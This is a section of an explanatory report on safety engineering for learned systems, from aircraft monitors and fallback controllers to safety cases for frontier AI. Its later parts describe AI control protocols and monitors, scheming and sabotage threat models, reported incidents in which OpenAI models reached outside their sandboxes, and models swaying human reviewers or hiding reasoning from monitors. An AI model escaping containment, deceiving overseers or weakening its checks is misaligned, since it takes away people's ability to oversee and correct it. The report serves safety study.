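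Under the draft, developers should also examine every operating point of the complex function, for example each combination of speed and altitude. At each point, a monitor must be able to detect misbehaviour and a recovery function must be able to keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, developers must add it or prohibit operation at that point. A drone whose only position monitor relies on satellite signals would have to stay out of streets where tall buildings block those signals.

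F3269 describes how to contain the network's behaviour, but developers still have to work out which behaviour to prevent. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (2022) uses STPA to identify such behaviour in a neural network that flies an aircraft in formation. The monitor has to prevent collisions and keep the aircraft inside a permitted area.

One aim of the revision was to let developers improve the complex function after certification with few changes to the certification. This would help with retraining, which otherwise undermines most of the earlier test evidence. But a retrained network may make more errors, or errors that the monitor is worse at detecting.

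### How much a monitor helps

Let e be the number of dangerous errors the network makes per hour, m the share of them that the monitor misses, a the number of false handovers per hour, and f the probability that the fallback fails when it takes over. Then

hazard rate ≈ e · m + (e · (1 − m) + a) · f.

The product e · m is the rate of errors that get past the monitor, and the rest is the rate of handovers that go wrong. The table gives hazardous events per million hours, assuming that the network makes one dangerous error per 1,000 hours and the fallback fails in one out of 10,000 handovers.

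| Monitor | Missed errors | Fallback failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| Misses 1% of errors, one false handover per 100 hours | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Misses 1% of errors, one false handover per hour | 10 | 100 | 110 |
| Misses 50% of errors, one false handover per 100 hours | 500 | 1 | 501 |

The better monitor reduces the hazard rate about ninetyfold. If it raises a false alarm every hour, most of that benefit disappears, because each unnecessary handover is another chance for the fallback to fail.

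The last row shows what happens when the monitor fails on the same inputs as the network. Suppose a team tests the monitor on a wide range of dangerous situations, 1% of them in fog, and it misses every one in fog and none of the others. Its measured miss rate is 1%. But if half of the network's errors happen in fog, the monitor misses half of those errors, and the hazard rate is about 45 times what the team would calculate from the test result.

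The relevant value of m is therefore the miss rate on the network's own errors, which are rare. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than 1% of them, engineers need a sample of about 300 errors, and the monitor must catch them all. If the network makes one error every 1,000 hours, collecting that sample takes 300,000 hours of operation. Engineers can insert artificial errors or search for real ones in simulation, but these may be easier for the monitor to catch than the errors that arise in service.

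False handovers can also stop a machine from doing its job. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) tested a filter that corrects a neural network's commands to a drone in a narrow maze. Before the network was trained, every flight without the filter hit a wall; the filter prevented these collisions, but no flight reached its goal. In one maze, a network trained with the filter completed the route, while a network that received the filter only after training stopped partway. Developers who plan to use such a filter may therefore do better to include it in training.

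### Collision avoidance with a safety net

Aircraft collision avoidance is unusual because engineers have the correct answer for every input on a fixed grid. ACAS X systems choose their advice from tables of scores for each possible instruction in each situation. The version that advises drones to turn left or right needs at least 4 GiB of memory for its tables, while a recent flight management computer has 512 MB. Researchers have therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the tables in less space.

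*Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) compared five widely used networks with the original tables. The networks agreed with the tables in 92% to 99% of states where the tables called for no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of states where they called for a turn. Some of the disagreements may be harmless, such as a strong left turn in place of a weak one, but high average accuracy hid the networks' worst results, which were in the states that mattered most.

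A safety net corrects such errors with a second, smaller table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey et al., 2021) introduced the design. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), Christensen, Stefani and colleagues built a public version for two simplified systems. They ran the networks on every state in the grid and stored the correct answer wherever a network was wrong. The software checks this table first and runs the network only if it finds no entry.

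| | Turn advice | Climb and descent advice |
|---|---|---|
| States in the grid | about 2.2 million | about 36 million |
| States the networks answer correctly | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| States stored in the correction table | about 7,500 | about 810,000 |
| Total size | 4.8 MiB | 223 MiB |

The state counts are calculated from the published grid sizes and percentages. On the grid, m is zero, because Christensen and colleagues found and stored every error. This is a much stronger result than testing a sample could give, but real aircraft fly between grid points. The software rounds each situation to the nearest point, whereas the original systems interpolate between several. The simplified systems also hold some quantities fixed, including aircraft speeds in the turning version. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a grid for the full drone system would have roughly 10,000 times as many states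 in each part.

When engineers have a complete table, they may not need a network. Boniol and colleagues compress the tables with binary decision diagrams, which store a repeated pattern of decisions once and reuse it. The diagrams reproduce the chosen advice exactly but omit the scores behind it. Both designs need a full list of correct answers, which nobody has for camera images.

### Run-time assurance in flight

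Singletary and colleagues tested their system on VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. It blends commands instead of switching abruptly:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × fallback's command.

When the aircraft is far from any limit, λ is 0 and the pilot has full control. As the aircraft approaches a limit, λ rises towards 1. Over five flights, the team ran 14 test scenarios with limits on acceleration, altitude and position. The aircraft stayed within all the limits, even when the pilot tried to exceed them.

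This is good evidence that the method can work on a fast, full-sized aircraft. It gives little information about rare failures, because 14 successes in 14 independent trials would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. The system also supervised a human pilot, although the team designed it for AI controllers too, and a network could produce sequences of commands that no test pilot would try.

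Boeing and Collins Aerospace have demonstrated run-time assurance around a neural network. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023) describes a test aircraft on which a network plans a route around another aircraft while a conventional planner prepares a backup. A monitor predicts the paths of both aircraft, assesses the two plans and selects one. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network, which tests the monitor directly, but the paper gives no counts of successes or failures. Formal verification of a Boeing collision-avoidance network revealed a case in which it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. An earlier project used a network for taxiing, and Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* reports that the architecture kept the aircraft safe despite defects in the network.

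### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A network trained only on signs will label a photograph of a snowplough as some kind of sign, often with high confidence. Engineers therefore add a detector that scores how unfamiliar each input is and switches to the fallback controller when the score passes a threshold.

According to the National Academies, these detectors miss some new objects because a network learns only the features it needs for its training task. If a new object differs from the training examples in a feature the network never learned to represent, it will look familiar to the detector. Training on more varied data helps but cannot guarantee that the data include every important kind of variation.

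*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors of unfamiliar images on a network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. The score is the chance that a detector rates a random unfamiliar image as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one, so guessing gives 50%. A simple detector based on the network's confidence scored about 76% when the new images resembled the training classes and 85% when they were clearly different. Another method, ASH, scored about 78% and 96%.

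A score of 96% can still mean many false handovers. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 95% of the clearly different images would also flag about 20% of familiar ones. Catching 95% of the similar images, on which ASH scored 78%, would mean flagging about 70% of familiar ones. A camera taking ten images a second would trigger the fallback almost continuously, so engineers have to combine evidence over several images or accept a lower detection rate.

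Testing is also difficult because once a team has collected unfamiliar examples, it will usually want to train on them, which makes them familiar. The team can hold some back for testing, but the results apply to future surprises only if those resemble the collected examples. The National Academies conclude that nobody can check whether they will before deployment.

### When there is no simple check or safe state

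A monitor can use a drone's position and speed to calculate whether the drone is about to leave its permitted area. No comparably simple calculation can determine whether a camera image contains a pedestrian. A monitor that could do this reliably would be about as complex as the detector it was checking and would probably need its own training data.

In the braking system, the computer could compare the network's results with a map of the airport's permanent No Entry signs and alert the crew if the map shows a sign ahead that the network has not confirmed. This would catch missed permanent signs if the map and the aircraft's position were accurate. It would not help if the network missed a temporary sign put up that morning, although detecting such signs is the most useful thing the network adds to the map.

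Certified Control is a partial answer, similar to Sha's sorting example. The main controller must supply evidence that its action is safe, such as selected lidar readings that show a clear path, and a small monitor checks only that evidence. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) also applies the Simplex design to perception and lets the learned and safety components cooperate. Such checks are better suited to detecting a solid obstacle than to identifying it or predicting what it will do next.

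The fallback also needs a safe state to put the system in. Stopping is an option for a driverless shuttle but not for an aircraft in flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German air-cargo study in which the drone ends its flight if it leaves its permitted area, which is acceptable only because it flies over unpopulated land. In space, stopping work may be safe but expensive. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) describes several kinds of intervention designed to keep a spacecraft on its mission.

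### People as the fallback

Many designs rely on a person when the automatic fallback is not enough. In one F3269 example, a pilot can disconnect a learned autopilot or take hold of the controls. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests in which either the software or a pilot could start the emergency response. A person can handle situations that the designers never considered, but only with enough time and reliable information.

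*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) treats advance warning as a requirement because an alert is useful only if the pilot still has time to abandon the manoeuvre. The time people need varies widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 people in a driving simulator to take back control at about 112 km/h in non-emergency conditions. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers watching the road and 6.1 seconds for those busy with another task. The slowest driver would have travelled about 800 metres before taking over.

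People react faster in an emergency, so these figures are not direct estimates for a car about to crash, but they show why a designer can't use the average. A five-second warning would have been too short for nearly half of the attentive drivers. The three seconds Pai allows in the braking system are easier to defend because the pilot is already steering the aircraft and only has to brake.

A person may also depend on the same faulty information as the machine. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected. The crew took over with the same unreliable readings that had caused the disconnection, and the aircraft crashed less than five minutes later, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, describes this sequence in its 2012 final report. In the hazard formula, the fallback's failure probability f has to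 be the probability that a surprised crew fails in the conditions that cause handovers, which may be far higher than on an ordinary flight.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act (2024) requires several of these practices from providers of high-risk AI systems, such as systems that assess job applicants or perform a safety function in certain regulated products.

| Subject | Main duty |
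|---|---|
| Risk management (Article 9) | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance |
| Documentation (Article 11) | Describe the design, data, testing and risk management before the system goes on sale, and keep the description up to date |
| Logging (Article 12) | Build the system so that it can record relevant events automatically throughout its life |
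| Human oversight (Article 14) | Let people understand, override and stop the system, and make them aware of the tendency to rely on it too much |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Achieve an appropriate level of both, and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults |

Under Article 15, providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans". This wording makes redundancy optional and sets no failure rate, so providers still have to work out whether a particular monitor and fallback are good enough. Logs of handovers would help, especially if they recorded the input and the network's proposed action, because engineers could then estimate how often the monitor intervened unnecessarily. Errors that the monitor missed would be harder to find because they cause no handover.

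These duties do not yet apply, because the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft and cars come under separate EU safety laws, and most of the Act's duties do not bind their makers directly. Regulators must instead take those duties into account when they write AI rules under the aviation and vehicle laws, so the duties would apply to a learned braking alert through EASA's rules.

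## Applying the lifecycle to general-purpose AI models

The methods described so far start from a product's purpose. Engineers can list the functions of an aircraft braking system, describe the taxiways where it will operate, and decide how to install it. General-purpose models, such as the language models behind ChatGPT and Gemini, have no single function. One customer may use a model to summarise hospital letters while another uses it to write payment software. The developer sells access to the model and may never learn what most customers do with it.

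This removes the starting point of several methods. In a functional hazard assessment, the severity of a failure depends on the function. If a model leaves a sentence out of a summary of a football match, nobody is harmed, but a sentence left out of a summary of a hospital letter could be an allergy warning. To calculate a failure probability, engineers need to know how often each kind of input arrives, and nobody can state those frequencies for a product that accepts any text.

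Change control is also harder. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many applications depend on models that another company maintains and may update without notice. A hospital that tested its letter summariser in March could be running a different model in April.

Even the developer of a general-purpose AI model can't write a full specification in advance. According to Lee and colleagues, developers train these models on a simple objective, such as predicting the next piece of text, and discover afterwards what the models can do. A model's capabilities also vary with the prompt, later training and the surrounding software, so the list of hazards can keep growing after the design is finished.

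### Defining an operating domain anyway

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that engineers should define an operating domain even for general-purpose models. The security company Trail of Bits published the paper in March 2023, and its examples of such models include GPT-3. Khlaaf reasons that each use brings its own risks, so nobody can assess a model for every conceivable use at once. Aviation regulators likewise certify a particular aircraft design rather than vehicles in general. Khlaaf therefore wants a separate risk assessment for each intended use.

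The proposed description of a domain has five parts. The table applies them to the invented hospital example:

| Part of the domain | What assessors describe | Letter summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field and the task | Summaries of hospital letters for family doctors |
| People | Users, people the data describe, and the exact role of any human reviewer | The doctor who reads the summary, the patient it concerns |
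| Vector | Data, model, software and interfaces through which harm could arise | Scanned letters, the model, the records system |
| Protected characteristics | Traits such as age, disability and language | Patients whose letters are in a second language |
| Assets | Data, equipment, money and staff | Patient records |

Assessors have to consider every part, even where they expect no risk, and then rate each hazard by severity and likelihood. Khlaaf also lists nine roles that a "human in the loop" might have, because a promise to involve a person doesn't specify what that person should do.

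Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihoods, noting that the design of a model determines how it learns but not what it learns. The domain is also hard to enforce. A car can block its automated mode away from a motorway, but a language model often can't detect whether the person asking for a summary is a doctor or a novelist. The hospital can restrict the summariser to hospital letters, but the model's developer usually can't unless it also builds the product.

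### Assessing capabilities instead

The rival approach is to assess what a model can do, whatever its use. If no prompt can get useful help with a biological weapon from a model, assessors can rule out that hazard without knowing who the model's customers are. Lee and colleagues include such capability-based claims in their catalogue of safety arguments for AI.

OpenAI assesses its models this way. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities. A model reaches the "High" level if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the "Critical" level if it could open unprecedented new ones. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level, and also during development at the Critical level. The levels resemble assurance levels in aviation in that worse possible consequences call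 for stricter controls, but OpenAI assigns them based on a model's capabilities, not its function in a product. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks.

For example, in August 2026 OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have critical cybersecurity capabilities and extended its strictest monitoring to all of Astra's work with tools, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company could do this before Astra had any customers, and without predicting who they would be.

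However, a threshold is only as reliable as the measurement it uses. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports a later OpenAI proposal that companies should prove their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit. OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity (a measure of how well a model predicts text) and other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

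Capability thresholds also leave out most ordinary failures. OpenAI prioritises a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irreversible. A missing allergy warning may kill a patient, but it is not a new kind of risk, so the hospital cannot use the thresholds to judge whether its summariser is safe.

The two approaches therefore suit different organisations. A developer can measure a model's capabilities before it knows the uses, while the hospital knows the use but can't easily test for weapons knowledge. An AI company that uses its own model on its own computers can take both approaches. It chooses the tasks, the tools and the people in charge, so the argument that a general-purpose model has no bounded domain is much weaker in this case.

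### STPA of an AI company's own agent

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to a deployment in which an AI company has a language-model agent run research experiments. The agent can browse the web and read and change code in an internal repository, and the company doesn't know whether it can trust the agent. The scenario comes from *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al.), which outlines how a company could argue that its safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were trying to cause it.

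Mylius treats the whole company as the system and describes it using 14 entities, with only the internet outside the boundary. The entities inside include the agent, the employee who gives it tasks, a less capable model that checks its work, a second copy of the agent that also checks it, a human auditor, the software that passes work between them, and the team that can shut everything down.

The analysis starts with six possible losses, of which Mylius follows one, the unauthorised loss of intellectual property. An existing threat model supplies 18 hazards, and the analysis concentrates on the agent sending sensitive data outside the company. Reversing the hazard gives a constraint, "The LLM agent must not transmit sensitive data to external entities". Mylius then draws the control structure, works through the control actions with STPA's four questions, and selects four unsafe actions to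 explain in detail:

| Control action | How it becomes unsafe | A scenario that could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The safety team shuts down the deployment | It acts too late after an attempt to send data out | Managers want urgent research finished, and security staff lack the authority to overrule them |
| The software clears the agent's memory | The command has no effect | The function has a bug, and nothing checks that the memory is empty |
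| The software asks a human auditor to check suspicious work | The auditor approves harmful work | The agent's output influences the auditor, and nobody checks the decision |
| The agent requests stored files | Information carries over between tasks that should be separate | Designers assumed that the agent would use files only for its work |

In the shutdown scenario, the monitor has detected the problem and the off switch works, so a team that tested only the technical safeguards would find nothing wrong. Mylius found that the earlier outline by Korbak and colleagues, which was not meant to be exhaustive, left implicit several factors that such tests would miss. In the AI companies' own safety frameworks, Mylius found mentions of workshops and discussions with experts but no systematic method for identifying hazards.

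The result can also structure a safety case. The company would claim that the deployment is safe because it prevents each loss, that it prevents each loss by preventing the related hazards, and so on down to evidence about individual scenarios. If the memory function changes, engineers can follow the links upwards to find the claims they must re-examine.

The study gives only modest evidence that STPA finds more than other methods. Mylius analysed a hypothetical deployment, and no equally skilled analyst tried the same task with a different method. Mylius accepts that other systematic methods might reach similar results. To indicate the effort involved, the paper cites a Google trial in which two engineers found defects after working part-time for five months. Looking for these defects earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That trial concerned the reliability of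 Google's online services, not the behaviour of AI agents.

### A safety case for Gemini and its reviewers

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes the debate about safety cases for frontier AI as still at an early stage. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro that concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

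Google DeepMind claims that a misaligned model could cause severe harm only if it had both the stealth of a top human expert and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of its own circumstances, such as how people oversee it. It then uses tests to argue that Gemini lacks at least one of these abilities, which would be enough to rule out such harm if both are necessary.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) compares this argument with practice in established safety-critical industries. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

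| What safety engineers expect | What the reviewers found |
|---|---|
| A definition of the system | Descriptions of the models and tests, but no boundary for the deployed system |
| A hazard log with causes, consequences and severities | Three threat models in prose: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions |
| An argument that the list of hazards is complete | None |
| A target for acceptable risk | None |
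| Links from safety requirements to tests, with confidence levels | Detailed evaluations without links to requirements or confidence targets |
| An estimate of the remaining risk | None |

The missing risk target affects everything below it in the table. Testers need a target to calculate how many trials are enough, so without one nobody can say whether the evaluations of Gemini were large enough or how much a single bad result should matter.

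The missing system definition is just as serious. To fill the gap, Barrett and colleagues drew their own model of an internal deployment with 11 components, including memory, tools, access controls, monitors and the people in charge. Google DeepMind's tests cover only the language model itself. The other components can give the model information and abilities that it lacks in a test. The reviewers therefore judged that the tests are moderate evidence that Gemini performs poorly on those tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacks the same abilities in use.

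They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The published case has the gap Khlaaf warned about, although the developer controls this use and could describe it.

Barrett and colleagues also looked for counterexamples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. Two faulty software releases caused such harm without anyone having to conceal anything. In July 2024, an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

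Knight Capital's loss of less than $500 million doesn't meet the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which is a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. CrowdStrike's update does meet it, since the reviewers estimate that it caused at least $2 billion in losses in the UK alone. That one case is enough to refute the general claim, but it doesn't show that Gemini could cause harm on that scale.

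The safety case also has no clear expiry date. Google DeepMind expected it to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months but did not tie this to any measurable condition. Barrett and colleagues note that developers are trying to improve planning and awareness of context because these make a model more useful, and the same improvements could invalidate the argument.

The reviewers held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for one or meant it as research. The missing documents may exist but be unpublished. The reviewers praised the case as unusually explicit and said that its gaps reflect the state of the field. Google DeepMind clarified the case's main claim before the review began and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the main text of the review reports no reply to the findings. Google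 DeepMind had already conceded some weaknesses in its original paper, where it described certain thresholds as "somewhat arbitrary" and acknowledged economic incentives to reduce oversight.

### Behaviour specifications as requirements

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models are one kind of published requirements document for general-purpose models. They describe how a model should behave, including whose instructions it should follow and when it should refuse. Because these documents have to cover almost any conversation, many of their statements are broad. A tester can check whether a model follows a rule against helping to make biological weapons, but an instruction to use good judgement is harder to test, much like the requirement "The shuttle shall be safe".

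When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it removed persuasion risks from the framework and named the Model Spec as one of the ways it would handle them. An engineer could therefore trace some of the Model Spec's requirements to a hazard, though only a broad one.

Khlaaf explains why following such a document perfectly would not make a model safe. Khlaaf classes alignment with human values as a system requirement because it expresses what people want the system to do. Safety requirements come from asking what harm the system could do while meeting that requirement. In Khlaaf's example, the system requirement is that an automated car must move into the correct lane for a turn. The car could do this and still cause a crash, so the related safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would force other road users to brake, accelerate or corner at more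 than 2 m/s².

Requirements can also conflict. If a user asks for an honest opinion of a business plan and mentions having staked everything on it, honesty and kindness may call for different answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on more than 300,000 generated requests that set one legitimate principle against another. The models' answers diverged significantly in over 70,000 cases. For OpenAI's models, frequent violations of the Model Spec were 5 to 13 times as common in high-disagreement cases. The researchers traced some of the disagreement to contradictions and ambiguous wording in the specifications.

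Those requests were deliberately difficult, so the figures don't show how often conflicts arise in ordinary use. They do suggest an easy way to review a specification. If several capable models interpret the same rule differently, its wording probably needs work. Engineers usually try to settle such conflicts before they build the product, whereas developers of language models may find them only when trained models disagree.

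Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) measured adherence more directly in *SpecEval*. They tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own published guidelines and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. Language models, including the developers' own, judged the responses. The researchers regard passing this test as a minimum, because a model should at least satisfy its developer's rules when judged by its developer's own model. If the model and the judge shared a blind spot, compliance would look better than it is.

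### The Hugging Face incident

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in July 2026 an OpenAI model targeted the open-source platform Hugging Face while trying to complete a task. In lifecycle terms, the hazard was a model that could act on computers outside its authorised environment.

OpenAI had evidently foreseen this hazard in general terms, since it ran such models in sandboxes, isolated environments that restrict what a program can reach. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. That suggests the weakness lay more in the architecture, and in the evidence that the sandbox would hold, than in hazard identification. A separate question is whether anyone had specified how strong the sandbox needed to be and tested it against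 models that capable.

The company's response after the incident reached several steps of the lifecycle:

| Step | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|
| Design | Stronger isolation of untrusted code, tighter network limits, fewer standing privileges, and later no live internet access during frontier training |
| Verification | Repeated attempts by teams of its strongest models to break the containment |
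| Operation | Monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools |
| Change control | An assessment of each paused workload before it resumed, and a safety review before a model moves to the next stage |

Help Net Security reports that the extra monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered.

The first redesign did not eliminate the hazard. In September, a model in training gained limited internet access despite the network isolation, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research workload's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

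That figure covers only the last part of the response. Under the targets OpenAI announced in August, its systems should raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. A harmful action could therefore continue for about an hour even if everyone met the targets. Engineers calculate how far a drone near the edge of its permitted area will travel while the monitor and fallback react. A comparable calculation for an agent would estimate how much it could do in an hour, and would probably show that the sandbox has to hold for at least that long.

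### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) moves the safety argument to an earlier stage. It proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a full safety case, but doubts that AI developers can yet match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge as models become more capable.

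The timing matters because a training run can itself be hazardous. A language-model agent that practises with software tools may affect real computers long before its developer decides whether to release it, so a safety case written only for deployment would come too late. A sign detector, by contrast, can't harm anyone while it learns from stored photographs.

卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes how the review would work:

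1. The training team writes the safety case, covering alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Another member of staff writes a dissenting report that looks for flaws and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
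4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.
5. If a new problem could invalidate the safety case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company starts its plan for pausing all affected runs.

A senior leader is directly responsible for the case, and the company considers this in performance reviews. After a serious incident, OpenAI would also publish its findings.

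Barrett and colleagues warn that people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence in its favour, and they recommend that reviewers try to prove the system unsafe. The dissenting report is a sensible response to this problem. But the employee who writes it works for the same company as the training team and faces the same commercial pressures, so outside reviewers would still help. The individual vetoes make approval harder than a majority vote would, but if the safety case omits a hazard, every reviewer may miss it.

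The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. Neither account mentions a numerical risk target or a hazard log, both of which the reviewers found missing from Google DeepMind's case. By November, OpenAI described safety cases as a process it had introduced and said that the new requirements were slowing its releases. This is a real change in how the company works, but it does not yet show that the arguments in its safety cases are sound.

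### Do layered safeguards fail together?

OpenAI's November post describes four layers of protection, arranged so that if one fails, others can prevent the harm, limit it or raise an alert. The value of this redundancy depends on how many causes of failure the layers share, and there is little direct evidence about how many they do. Barrett and colleagues warn that many instances of one model can fail together because they share the same weights, but they offer no measurements.

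Safeguards can share weights too. In the deployment that Mylius analysed, one checker is a second copy of the agent it checks. The model that rewrites suspicious work is a second copy of another checker, so it may overlook whatever that checker overlooked. Studies of correlated errors suggest that even models from different companies may share blind spots.

A less obvious link arises when AI helps to build its own safeguards. Barrett and colleagues describe how a model that contributes to monitoring or evaluation software could weaken the checks on its successors. They rate the plausibility of this as low to moderate but rising. It could happen even without a misaligned model, because staff who rely on AI for more and more of their work may gradually lose the understanding they need to notice mistakes.

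Layers can also depend on the same information. Monitors and alignment tests would both work less well if a model's written reasoning stopped revealing what it is about to do. According to InfoCom, OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as models become more capable. Human reviewers are another layer that can fail. In Google DeepMind's tests of decision sabotage, models swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time.

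Developers can remove some of these links. OpenAI's September guidelines would prevent automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning during training, so training is less likely to teach the model to disguise that reasoning from monitors. The 35-second stop control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models and doesn't depend on a shutdown mechanism in each research project, so a fault in one project is less likely to disable its off switch.

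A developer would have to count joint failures to find out how much dependence remains. Suppose a team makes 1,000 test attempts to cause harm, containment fails in 50, and monitoring misses 50. If the two failed independently, both would fail in about 2.5 attempts. If both failed in 25, the combination would fail ten times as often as it would under independence. OpenAI says that it evaluates whether its combined protections are sufficient at each stage. Publishing the joint and separate counts would let outsiders judge how much protection each extra layer adds.
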